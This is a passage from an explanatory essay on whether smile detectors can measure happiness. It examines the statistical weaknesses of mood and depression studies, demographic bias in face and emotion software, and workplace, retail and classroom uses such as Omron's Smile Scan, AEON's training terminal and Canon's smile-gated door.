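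The evidence for the daily rhythm has a similar weakness. In *A Population Approach to the Study of Emotion*, Stone, Schwartz and colleagues asked 909 women to reconstruct their emotions over one working day. Google compared their answers with the smiles of 233 men and women recorded about two decades later. The match is evidence that both groups had a similar working day, with a livelier evening, but it can't show that a participant who smiled more at 8 p.m. was happier then than at 3 p.m.

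### What does "smile intensity" measure here?

Like earlier detectors, the network outputs the probability of a smile, not its breadth. Taking the logarithm adds another difficulty because it spreads out the many very low probabilities. A change from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as a change from 10% to 100%, even though the person isn't smiling at either 0.1% or 1%.

In a hypothetical example, a woman appears in 100 clips on each of two days. On Monday she smiles clearly in ten clips, which the network gives a probability of 0.9, and the other 90 get 0.001. On Tuesday she never smiles, but every clip gets 0.002, perhaps because the light is better. The average base-10 logarithm is −2.70 on both days, so it doesn't distinguish the day with ten clear smiles from the day with none.

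The researchers used the logarithm of the smile probabilities because smiles are rare and the raw values were heavily skewed. A yes-or-no count would have lost information about faint smiles, but they could have also reported the share of clips with a clear smile as a check on the result. They excluded underexposed frames, but the link between light exposure and smile intensity could still come partly from how the network responds to a brighter face. The weekend effect remained after they adjusted for the light measured by the phone, so brighter weekends are unlikely to explain all of it.

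### What did the participants agree to?

Google originally collected the videos to test whether phones could measure heart rate. Participants signed a consent form that covered general research and development and warned that someone could identify them. A light on the phone showed when the camera was recording. Clips left the phone only after the participant had reviewed and approved them. An ethics board approved the study.

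The participants did not know that anyone would analyse their smiles. The researchers rightly present this as a scientific strength, because people who know that a camera is studying their expressions may change them. But it also gave the participants no chance to refuse, and someone who is happy to have their pulse measured might not want their mood inferred. A general consent form can permit a new analysis without telling people what it might reveal about them.

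The Mood Meter's makers, by contrast, told passers-by on the screen that it was a live feed and that "no information is recorded", and they explained the project on a sign beside each camera. In the survey, 73% rated the Mood Meter as more non-intrusive than intrusive. This openness made the smiles somewhat less spontaneous, since people who knew that the camera was counting smiles often smiled at it on purpose.

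The review process may also have affected Google's data. The typical participant approved about 84% of their clips, and the researchers never received the rest. If people were more likely to delete clips in which they were crying or looked miserable, the remaining clips would underrepresent their worst moments.

### Comparing faces with the same person's reports

Testing whether a face reveals mood requires data on both from the same person. In *MoodCam*, Islam, Zhang and Bae (2024) collected such data from 25 people over four weeks. An Android app captured a ten-second burst of images whenever participants unlocked their phones or opened certain apps. It measured 12 action units, the probability of a smile, eye opening, head position and face shape. Three times a day, it prompted participants to rate their valence and arousal from −4 to 4.

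The researchers counted any rating of 0 or above as "high" and trained models to distinguish high from low ratings. They tested each model on a person whose data they had left out of its training. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Mood to be predicted | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey, from the previous 30 minutes | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average for the day | 0.64 | 0.58 |
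| Average for the next day, from one day of data | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Average for the next day, from two days of data | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The 0.64 for valence is better than chance, and better than the 0.51 that Islam and colleagues cite for a 678-person study that used other phone sensors. It is still too low to judge how an individual feels.

If random noise were the main problem, a whole day of faces should predict the day's average mood better than half an hour of faces predicts the mood at one moment. But the AUC for valence was 0.64 in both cases, and the AUC for arousal was lower for the whole day. These results give no sign that averaging solves the problem, though with only 25 people the evidence is weak, and a daily average may be harder to predict for other reasons.

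The smile measure's contribution was inconsistent. Removing it lowered the AUC for valence at the time of the survey from 0.64 to 0.56, but slightly raised the AUC for the daily average, to 0.65.

Some of the paper's other scores may be less impressive than they look. The F1 for predicting the next day's valence reached 0.85, but a program that always predicted a pleasant day would have an F1 of 0.86 if three quarters of days were pleasant. The same model's AUC was 0.61.

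### More smiling in depressive periods

In *FacePsy*, Islam and Bae (2024) used the same app to look for signs of depression, apparently in the same 25 people. Participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, at the start, middle and end of the four weeks. The researchers classed a two-week period as depressive if the scores at both its start and end showed at least mild symptoms. This gave 14 depressive periods and 30 others.

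The smile detector's output was higher in the depressive periods. In the afternoon, for instance, the average smile probability was 0.11 in depressive periods and 0.07 in the others. A system that treated smiles as a sign of good mood would have rated mood as better in the depressive periods.

Islam and Bae suggest that some participants may have been hiding depression behind a smile, but they could not confirm this. The finding is also open to doubt because two pieces of software that should respond to much the same movement produced opposite results. AU12, the lip-corner movement, was weaker in the depressive periods, with an average morning intensity of 0.31 compared with 0.41.

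The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The researchers tested 1,280 measurements and found 158 statistically significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 64 if the measurements were independent. They analysed 544 days separately, but every day in a two-week period had the same label, so there were only 44 labelled periods to compare, and a few people with unusual faces or habits could produce a difference.

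A model that used only smile probability had an AUC of 0.52 on people it had not seen before, almost the same as guessing. Its AUC rose to 0.63 when the training data included earlier days from the same person, and under the same condition a model using the most informative measurements of the whole face and head reached 0.81. Part of this improvement may come from recognising the person. If a woman's first five days are all labelled "depressive", a model can label her sixth day correctly by learning what her face usually looks like, without detecting any change in how she feels.

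Islam and Bae cite a larger study, MoodCapture, which had a similarly modest result. It used phone images from 177 people over 90 days to detect depression. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on depressed and non-depressed cases, was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The images were taken while people answered survey questions, so they may not represent ordinary phone use.

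No published follow-up to Google's study appears to have added the participants' own reports of mood. Such a follow-up would not need a much larger sample. The researchers already had 1,387 daily records from 217 people who also wore a fitness tracker, and about 780 independent records would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of only 0.1 between a person's smiling and their mood from day to day. Asking participants each evening how their day had felt would make that test possible, and asking about time spent with other people would help to separate the effect of happiness on smiling from the effect of company. The questions might make participants more aware of their expressions, but the researchers could measure that effect by not asking a randomly chosen group.

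## Do the systems work equally well for everyone?

A smile detector can be less accurate for some people than for others. Suppose the camera above the till now faces the customers. It can fail one of them in three ways:

1. The software doesn't find her face, so she never enters the count.
2. It finds her face but misreads the movement, for example by missing her smile.
3. It reads the movement correctly, but her smiles mean something different from most people's.

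In 2009, the San Diego researchers behind GENKI called it an "open secret" that face software did much worse on people with dark skin. Whitehill and colleagues reported a pilot test on GENKI faces, using their own face detector and one from OpenCV, a free software library:

| Task | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face found, group's own detector | 81% | 71% |
| Face found, OpenCV | 87% | 71% |
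| Smile classified correctly | 97.5% | 90% |

Errors in finding faces and in classifying smiles compound. If the smile accuracy also holds for the faces that the group's detector finds, the system finds and correctly classifies 79% of white faces (0.81 × 0.975) and 64% of Black faces (0.71 × 0.90).

The sample was very small, and its exact size is unclear. The paper gives a total of 141 faces but lists 79 white and 52 Black faces, which add up to 131. The 52 may be a misprint for 62. Either way, the smile result is based on about two errors for white faces and five or six for Black faces. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap in the group's own face detector runs from about −5 to 25 points.

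### Faces that the software misses

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) reports that commercial face detectors also missed darker faces more often than lighter ones and, to a lesser extent, older faces more often than younger ones. The differences were smallest for IBM's software, probably because IBM had improved it after an earlier audit exposed its bias.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally into darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's face-detection score was 3.4 points lower for darker-skinned people, while the other two services had gaps of less than half a point. But celebrity photographs are probably better lit than footage from a ceiling camera in a shop.

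In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested how three commercial and three academic face detectors handle poor images. They added 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and snow, to 66,662 pictures at five strengths, which produced five million images. The damage changed the detectors' output more for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light. These disparities were generally at least as large in the commercial detectors as in the academic ones.

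An earlier version of the study, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), reported an average error of 8.5% for lighter skin and 9.7% for darker skin. The researchers used each detector's output on the undamaged picture as the correct answer, so a face it missed there didn't count as an error. The figures therefore don't show how many faces the detectors miss in ordinary photographs.

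A shop might never notice that its system misses some customers' faces, because a missed face produces no score to check. The shop's average smile score would give too much weight to customers whose faces are easily detected.

### Smiles that the software misreads

Google tested the smile model from its 2025 phone study on 10,721 images, each labelled by five people. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* reports very similar accuracy for every group:

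| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Male / female | 90.6% / 91.2% |
| Under 20 / 20–60 / over 60 | 90.6% / 90.9% / 91.0% |
| Light / medium / dark skin | 90.9% / 91.6% / 91.3% |

These results are far more even across groups than those of the GENKI pilot, and they come from a much larger test. But the two tests used different images and labelling rules, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

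A detector can also be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of errors. Suppose a developer tests one on 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, with 50 smiles in each set. It misses nine of the men's smiles, reports nine false smiles among the women, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 91% for both sexes, but it reports 41 smiles for the men and 59 for the women. A company that used it to compare customers' happiness would wrongly conclude that the women were happier.

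In Google's phone study, women's smile intensity was 0.27 units higher than men's, after adjustment for age, activity and other factors. The women may really have smiled more, but the accuracy figures can't rule out that the detector contributed to the difference.

The celebrity audit found a larger difference between the sexes. It used ten smiling and ten non-smiling photographs of each person, so guessing would be right half the time. Amazon's smile detector was 94% accurate overall and Microsoft's was 80% accurate. Both were less than one percentage point more accurate for darker skin than for lighter skin, but Amazon's was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, and Microsoft's 4.5 points. Clarifai's was about equally accurate for darker and lighter skin, but its overall accuracy of 56% was only slightly better than guessing.

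All three services were least accurate for lighter-skinned men, although darker-skinned women had the worst results on most of the audit's other tasks. One possible reason is that detectors use features other than the mouth as clues. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) describes an experiment by other researchers on a classifier trained on CelebA. The classifier became more likely to report a smile when the researchers digitally removed a person's beard or added lipstick and changed nothing else.

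### Anger and contempt in smiling faces

Software that names emotions can give unequal results for different people even when it detects their smiles correctly. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The sample was 400 official portraits, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*.

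In *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue writes that, on average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft rated them three times as contemptuous. These ratios don't show how high the scores were, since a score of 2% is also twice a score of 1%.

Black and white players might have smiled to different degrees, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still rated the Black players as angrier. Microsoft's software rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as smiles widened. Face++ detected the Black player Darren Collison's smile but still scored him nearly as high for anger as for happiness. The study covers only male athletes and the 2018 versions of the software.

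Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They tested the models on FairFace, a collection in which annotators had judged each person's race by eye. They then took a sample of faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and checked how many were in fact smiling or neutral:

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
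|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

All the differences from white faces were statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino faces. By this count, at most 44% of the negative labels for white faces could have been right, compared with 16% for Black faces. A security guard would therefore have less reason to trust the label "angry" if the person was Black.

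The table shows what share of the models' negative labels went to smiling people, not how often the models gave a smiling person a negative label. Suppose a model gives negative labels to 5% of smiling faces and 40% of other faces, whatever the person's race. If 60% of one group's photographs show smiles, 16% of its negative labels will fall on smiling faces. If 80% of another group's photographs show smiles, the figure will be 33%, even though the model treats the two groups identically. Khan and Stinson's percentages may partly reflect such differences in how many of each group's photographs show smiles.

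### Do newer models have smaller gaps?

Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained seven models on four web collections and measured recall, the share of faces labelled "happy" that each model recognised. The table shows results for four of the models, with gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Model | Recall for "happy" | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
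|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 86.7% | 17.1 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| MobileNet | 86.8% | 16.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| CEPrompt | 88.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| POSTER | 89.1% | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.5 |

CEPrompt and POSTER, which specialise in facial expressions, had overall recall only about two points higher than the general-purpose models but roughly half the racial gap. Their gaps by race and sex were still far larger than Google's gaps by skin tone and sex, while their gaps by age were about the same as Google's. The studies measured different things, though, since Google scored accuracy at detecting smiles. Hosseini and colleagues also used software to assign each person's race, sex and age, and its mistakes could have hidden real gaps or created false ones.

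Some groups have too few test images for reliable figures. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, found only 52 dark-skinned faces among 2,864 AffectNet test images. That is an average of six or seven faces for each of the eight emotions, so one photograph can change recall by about 15 percentage points, which is more than the largest recall gap they report (11 points).

How Cabanas and colleagues measured skin tone also affected whether their model appeared more precise for dark-skinned or light-skinned faces. Its precision for "happiness" on dark-skinned faces was 70% with a standard colour formula and 33% with their own, which also accounts for hue. On light-skinned faces it was 56% or 58%, depending on the formula.

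### When the labels are biased

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with observers' labels. If observers judge the same smile differently on different people, a model can reproduce their bias and still get a perfect score.

Chen and Joo tested this by comparing faces on which software had detected both AU6 and AU12. They first checked the software against expert coding of 24,600 images. For AU12, it was right on 88.7% of men's faces and 88.5% of women's. The table shows how often annotators had labelled the matched faces "happy".

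| Collection | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% |

In the web collections, women were more likely to be labelled "happy", even after the researchers controlled for smile strength. Men were more likely to be labelled "angry" than women with the same relevant facial movements. The researchers found no such difference in the laboratory collections, possibly because experts had vetted the images.

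Suppose 100 men and 100 women give the same smile, and 70 in each group feel happy. At AffectNet's rates, annotators would label 78 of the men and 86 of the women happy. A model that reproduced those labels exactly would score 100% accuracy for both sexes, but it would overcount happy men by 8 and happy women by 16. Researchers could detect this error only by asking the people how they felt. Google's similar results across groups have the same limitation, because they also measure agreement with raters.

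Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, but white faces dominated their data. Khan and Stinson cite research in which observers judged faces more negatively when they saw the person as being of a different race. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a business-school publication, that a Black sales assistant might need "huge smiles" just to seem pleasant.

### When the same smile means something else

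Even a detector that found every face and read every smile correctly could mislead, because people differ in when they smile. Consider three invented people, each of whom is happy half the time:

| Person | Smiles when happy | Smiles when not happy | Smiles overall | Happy, given a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles mainly when happy | 40% | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Smiles at most people out of politeness | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
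| Has reduced facial movement | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 80% |

A system that counted smiles would rank the polite person as the happiest, although that person's smiles are the weakest evidence of happiness. Politeness also depends on local custom, and Google's researchers acknowledge that their US findings may not apply in cultures with different norms about showing emotion.

The person with reduced movement might have Parkinson's disease, which can make the face less mobile without making the person less happy. Their smiles are as informative as those of someone who smiles mainly when happy, but a system that counts smiles would find only a tenth as many.

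Facial paralysis can cause errors both in detecting smiles and in inferring emotion from them. A detector trained on symmetrical smiles may miss the lopsided smile of someone with paralysis on one side of the face. Someone with paralysis on both sides may be unable to smile, so the detector will correctly report no smile even when the person is happy.

Some autistic people smile less in conversation, or smile at moments that others don't expect. Apple's face-tracking software detected nearly all the clear smiles in Dotzer and colleagues' videos from an autism clinic, but the test didn't measure what the children felt.

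The audits above compared people by sex, age, race or skin tone. A product could do well on all of those comparisons and still misjudge most people with Parkinson's disease.

### What would help?

More varied training photographs can help software find faces and read facial movements. Only 4% of the AffectNet and RAF-DB images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin. Cabanas and colleagues tried to correct AffectNet's imbalance through data augmentation, which typically alters copies of existing pictures rather than adding new people, but fairness on the test images didn't improve.

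Auditors can push companies to improve, but perhaps only on the tasks they measure. Earlier auditors had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in classifying gender. By 2019, Raji and colleagues found that the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was at most half a point on that task, but about 29 points in estimating age.

Biased labels need a different remedy. Adding annotators averages out individual quirks but not a stereotype that they all share, so it matters who the annotators are. Another option is to tie the labels more closely to movement. Chen and Joo changed some of ExpW's labels so that men and women with the same action units were equally likely to count as happy. They then tested models on a set in which 36% of each sex had happy faces:

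| Training labels | Women classified as happy | Men classified as happy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 33.4% |
| Adjusted | 36.6% | 36.0% |

They also developed a method that does not change the labels. During training, it penalises the network unless it represents two faces with the same action units as more alike than two faces with different ones. This cut the average gap between the sexes from 5.9 points to 0.6 in one type of network and from 7.9 to 2.8 in another. Both methods make the output depend more on movement and less on sex, but neither is evidence that people with those movements feel happy.

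If people differ in how much they smile, a system can compare each person with their own average, as Google did. It would then no longer rate the person with reduced movement as constantly unhappy. But that person smiles only 3 percentage points more often when happy, compared with 30 points for someone who smiles mainly when happy, so the system would still detect little change in their mood. It could learn what each person's smiles mean by repeatedly asking how they feel, but then it would depend on the questions it was supposed to replace. A shop can't do either for a customer it has never recorded.

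The remaining option is not to infer feelings. Khan and Stinson recommend that developers present these systems as tools for reading people's deliberate signals, not their innermost emotions. For instance, a camera that takes a picture when everyone smiles doesn't need to infer who is happy, but it must detect faces and smiles equally well for everyone.

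## What has facial emotion inference been used for?

The simplest product built on smile detection is the camera's smile shutter. Companies have since used similar software to choose advertisements, train shop assistants, open office doors and rank job applicants. As the decisions become more serious, mistakes do more harm, and the people on camera usually have less chance to refuse. Some of the best-known examples never got beyond a trial or a patent.

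### Taking a photograph

In 2007 Sony began selling cameras with a smile shutter, which takes a picture when the software detects a smile. The photographer switches the function on, the subjects usually know someone is taking their picture, and nobody draws a conclusion about their feelings. If the software misses a smile, the photographer can press the button instead. The main risk is unequal accuracy, as in the small GENKI pilot.

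The same software can serve very different purposes. The Japanese company Omron spent more than ten years developing its OKAO Vision package, using five million face images. Atsumi (渥美, 2010), a manager at an Omron subsidiary, lists digital cameras, security, marketing, robots and health devices among its uses. Omron also put it into Smile Scan, a terminal that scores employees' smiles.

### Testing advertisements

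In a typical advertising test, people agree to switch on their webcams and watch a commercial at home. Software measures their expressions frame by frame, and the advertiser compares average responses to different commercials. People can decline to take part, and the advertiser uses the results to judge the commercials rather than individual viewers.

Researchers connected with Affectiva, the company behind the AM-FED videos, published several tests of whether facial expressions can predict how viewers respond to videos and ads. In *Predicting Online Media Effectiveness Based on Smile Responses Gathered Over the Internet*, McDuff, Demirdjian and colleagues used over 1,500 recordings to classify whether viewers liked a clip and wanted to see it again. A later analysis, *Predicting ad liking and purchase intent*, covered more than 12,000 responses from 1,223 people to 170 ads. Detectable expressions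 were sparse, but averages over many viewers showed clear patterns. The model predicted liking with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The ads averaged about 70 responses each. Averaging 70 independent responses reduces random error by a factor of about eight, which isn't possible when assessing one person from a single smile.

Smiles seem to indicate what viewers think of an ad mainly when the ad is meant to be funny. *Predicting advertising effectiveness by facial expressions in response to amusing persuasive stimuli* describes a test of FaceReader, a commercial expression-recognition program, on more than 120,000 video frames. FaceReader's happiness scores rose with how much viewers liked the ad and the brand for ads of high or medium amusement, but not for less amusing ads.

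Viewers may also like a commercial without buying the product. According to Researchscape's *Do emotions in advertising drive sales*, Affectiva built a model of short-term sales using figures from the four weeks an ad aired and the month before. The model identified an ad's effect on sales with 69% accuracy from viewers' answers about its quality, 75% from facial coding, and a higher accuracy from the two combined.

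A six-point lead may not mean much. If the test had covered 200 ads, the lead would amount to 12 ads, and each percentage would have a margin of error of about six points. Affectiva, which sold facial coding, also had an interest in the result. Daniel McDuff, who led much of the research on ad liking, got mixed results when he used webcam recordings to predict sales for Mars, the confectionery company.

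A bolder marketing claim appeared in the headline of MarTech's *It's true*, which covered a study by Realeyes, another company that analyses viewers' faces. The claim was that smiling at an ad means sales will go up. When the reporter objected that marketers had always known that happy viewers buy more, Realeyes' chief executive, Mihkel Jäätma, agreed that the study was "proving a truth". Even if the correlation is real, smiling may not cause the sales, because people may smile more at ads for brands they already like and buy.

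Advertisers can test whether smiles help predict sales without knowing whether the smiling viewers are happy. They need data from enough ads to tell whether using smiles predicts sales better than asking people does.

### Measuring customers and crowds

Hoque, in *MIT Mood Meter*, reports that Procter & Gamble, Shell, Intuit, State Farm, Fox News and Hisense sub-licensed part of the Mood Meter software to study customers' behaviour for marketing and to measure satisfaction. The licences were for internal research and development, so they are evidence of commercial interest but not of a working product in shops. Customers in a shop have not volunteered for a test, and the shop may never learn whether its smile counts are right.

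The Mood Meter's creators also thought the technology could help public speakers and comedians connect with their audiences, according to Popular Science's *MIT Meter Measures the Mood of Passers-By*. A comedian wants laughter, so here the visible response is close to what the user cares about.

Event organisers have bought crowd measurements too. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that the company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that the puppies and ice cream at an event had been more engaging than the open bar. Even if the software measured faces perfectly, it could have ranked the two attractions wrongly by enjoyment, because puppies make people smile, while guests deep in conversation at a bar may enjoy themselves just as much while smiling less.

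Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, oversaw camera trials at eight stations, including London Euston and Manchester Piccadilly. Most of the work concerned safety and crowding, but cameras near ticket barriers also sent pictures of passengers to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated their age, sex and emotion, according to documents that the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained and *Wired* reported in 2024. The documents suggested using the results to measure passenger satisfaction and increase revenue from advertising and shops.

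The technology's supplier said it had dropped emotion detection during the trials and had stored no images while the feature was on. Passengers who objected could only have avoided the station, if they knew about the trial at all. The results would also have been hard to interpret, because a commuter at a ticket barrier may be straight-faced while looking for her ticket or smile at a message from a friend.

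### Warning drivers and assessing patients

Some systems monitor people's faces to protect them. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) describes truck cameras that use Visage Technologies software to check the driver's face for signs of fatigue or lost concentration. Affectiva also moved from advertising into cars, and Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought it in 2021.

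Fatigue is a bodily state with visible effects, such as eyelids that stay closed for longer. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, but a correct one may save a life. Detecting a driver's anger or stress, by contrast, has all the problems of inferring emotion from a face. In van Elburg and colleagues' simulated ride, software classified most of the uncomfortable passengers who reacted as "happy". Truck drivers also have less choice about being monitored than private car owners, and more reason to worry if their employer records the alarms.

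In health care, the best argument for reading faces concerns people who can't describe what they feel. PainChek, an app developed in Australia, assesses pain in people such as care-home residents with advanced dementia. A carer points a phone at the resident, and the software looks for nine facial signs of pain. The carer then completes a checklist covering voice, movement, behaviour and physical condition, and the app adds up a score from all 42 items. Fewer than a quarter of the items come from the face, and a carer who knows the resident can question the total. But the developers had to check the app against other observers' assessments, because many of the residents could not report their pain.

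Depression screening from faces is less advanced. Most patients can answer a questionnaire, so a camera is useful only if it adds information to their answers or reaches people who would never answer one. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are depressed, and the clinic uses a system about as accurate as MoodCapture, the phone-image study, that correctly classifies 61% of depressed patients and 61% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag 61 who were depressed and 351 who weren't, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. A doctor could follow each warning with an interview, but an insurer or employer who saw the warning might not.

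### Watching pupils

In 2018, a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, tried a classroom camera system from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance equipment. The system scanned the pupils every 30 seconds, recorded activities such as reading and writing, and sorted their facial expressions into seven types, including happy, angry and scared. The school presented it as a way to help teachers adapt their lessons.

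A teacher who notices that half the class looks lost can slow down, and software might help when a class is too large for the teacher to watch. But pupils frown when they concentrate as well as when they are confused, and the two call for different responses. Pupils at the school also said they had begun to behave differently because they felt watched, so they were probably feigning some of the attention the cameras recorded. They had little opportunity to opt out of the monitoring.

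### Scoring the smiles of service workers

Some employers in Japan have openly asked staff to smile for a camera. Keikyu, a railway company in the Tokyo area, introduced Omron's Smile Scan for 530 station employees in 2009. The software scored smiles from 0 to 100 based on eye movements, lip curves and wrinkles, according to Scientific American's *The science of smiles* (2009).

6abc reports that one employee, Endo, scored 0 when she looked grim in front of the camera and 70 when she broke into a broad grin a few seconds later. The software was measuring how well she could smile on request, which is what the company wanted to know, rather than how happy she was.

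The 6abc report calls the test optional, while Reuters' *Staff at a Japanese railway station check their smiles before beginning work* (2009) describes it as part of one worker's daily duties. *Say it with a smile* (Kujath, 2013) reports that the system saved each smile and compared it with the employee's best. Management said the scores didn't count towards staff ratings. By then, Omron had sold 370 of the systems to customers including banks, hospitals and government agencies.

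Keikyu's spokesman argued that smiling staff make travellers feel safe, especially foreigners arriving from Haneda Airport. His colleague Yabe Asuka had been sceptical of the extra task but came to think that it improved her mood. She may well be right, since Nicholas Coles and colleagues reported in 2022 that deliberately smiling slightly increased self-reported happiness in an experiment with 3,878 people in 19 countries. This supports smiling as an exercise, but a deliberate smile is still poor evidence of how someone felt beforehand.

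#### Training at AEON

In July 2024, the supermarket chain AEON introduced a terminal whose Japanese name means "Mr Smile". It analyses more than 450 facial features, as well as the volume, clarity and pitch of an employee's greeting. IoTBiz's *【イオン】笑顔・発声トレーニングAI端末「スマイルくん」を導入し、従業員のスキルアップを実現* reports that AEON's trainers had applied different standards for smiles and greetings, and that some employees didn't raise the corners of their mouths far enough or speak loudly enough. The company wanted to assess everyone by the same standard and give them instant feedback.

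Employees greet the terminal, ideally at the start of each shift, and earn points that take them to harder levels. Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* describes clerks being scored while they serve customers, but IoTBiz's more detailed account describes a training device. A database records each employee's progress, managers can compare shops and departments, and the best performers receive praise or awards.

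AEON first tried the terminal in eight shops with about 3,400 employees. Mystery shoppers visited over three months, and staff smiled and greeted customers about 1.6 times as often as before. AEON then extended the scheme to about 240 shops.

Mystery shoppers strengthened the trial by checking behaviour away from the terminal. But an increase of 1.6 times could mean a rise from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 80%, which would matter very differently to customers. The published account mentions no comparison with shops that didn't have the terminal, so some of the increase could have come from the extra attention to service. The trial measured whether staff smiled more, but not whether customers were more satisfied or how the staff felt. According to The Star's *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles* (2024), the announcement renewed a debate about workplace harassment.

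#### A smile to open the door

Canon Information Technology, the Japanese camera maker's Beijing subsidiary, had a system that let employees enter the office or book conference rooms only if they smiled. Nikkei Asia's *China's tech workers pushed to limits by surveillance software* reports that the company used the system in its own office and marketed it in Singapore.

Canon said it wanted a more pleasant atmosphere after the pandemic. A spokesperson said that most people are "just too shy to smile" and keep smiling once they get used to it, according to PetaPixel's *Canon Uses AI Cameras That Only Let Smiling Workers Inside Offices* (2021). Canon offered no measurements to support this. One user of the social network Weibo complained that companies were now manipulating workers' emotions as well as their time.

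PetaPixel's article describes the system as letting in only "happy employees", but a rule like Canon's destroys the link between smiling and happiness. Suppose a worker arrives happy on 60% of mornings. Left to herself, she smiles at the entrance on 70% of her happy mornings and 20% of the others. The probability that she is happy when she smiles is then

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 84%

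Once the door opens only when she smiles, she smiles every morning, so the probability falls back to 60%, which is what an observer would have guessed without a camera. The company's records would show employees always smiling, whatever their mood.

#### When smiling becomes work

In a 1983 study of flight attendants, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this kind of effort emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings, or the display of them, as part of a paid job. Employees can change only their facial expressions (surface acting) or try to feel what they are supposed to show (deep acting). A smile scanner gives both the same score if the smiles look the same.

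Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined 95 studies in 2011 and found that workers who did more surface acting tended to have worse well-being, while the link was much weaker for deep acting. Exhaustion may also make people more likely to fake a smile, so it is uncertain which causes which. None of this research tested Smile Scan or AEON's terminal, but a daily score gives a tired employee a reason to fake a smile even when no customer is present.

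Service workers had to smile long before anyone could measure their smiles, and a private score that helps someone practise may be less unpleasant than a supervisor's criticism. In *Automated Smile Police Monitor Employees*, Christensen worried about what happens when managers have such scores: "Once management has a number for something, it's all over." Keikyu said that it did not use smile scores in staff ratings. AEON uses them to compare shops and reward people, and Canon used a pass-or-fail smile check to control a door.

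### Reading faces in meetings

Office workers are the newer target. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) recalls a WeWork executive's idea of tracking moods in the company's co-working spaces with cameras and microphones. A prototype existed but gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles. The article goes on to list patents from four technology companies, only one of which involves reading faces. Tools that are on sale or in use are a separate matter:

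| System | Status | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|
| WeWork's mood tracker | prototype, never widely used | faces, possibly voices |
| Microsoft's meeting scorer | patent | faces, body language, room conditions, surveys |
| Amazon's emotion tracker | patent filing | voice |
| Nvidia's emotion software | patent filing | audio |
| Meta's wearable | patent | voice and surroundings |
| Microsoft's AffectiveSpotlight | research prototype | faces and head movements |
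| MorphCast | on sale | faces |
| Burger King's Patty | rollout announced in 2026 | what cashiers say |

The Microsoft patent *Meeting insight computing system* (Beernink, Escapa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that would give past meetings a quality score and help people schedule better ones, though most patents never become products. GeekWire lists body language, facial expressions and room temperature among the possible inputs.

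*Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) describes a device that would listen for sounds such as sighs and laughter. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a different Meta patent that does use faces, but to identify people and compile video highlights of an evening.

AffectiveSpotlight was meant to help online presenters, who have difficulty seeing their audience's reactions. ITPro's *Microsoft is building a Teams tool that can tell if you're bored* reports that it rated listeners' expressions and showed the presenter the most expressive person every 15 seconds. The presenter could then judge the face for herself. However, the tool would often show listeners with lively faces and might never show someone who listened intently with a still face.

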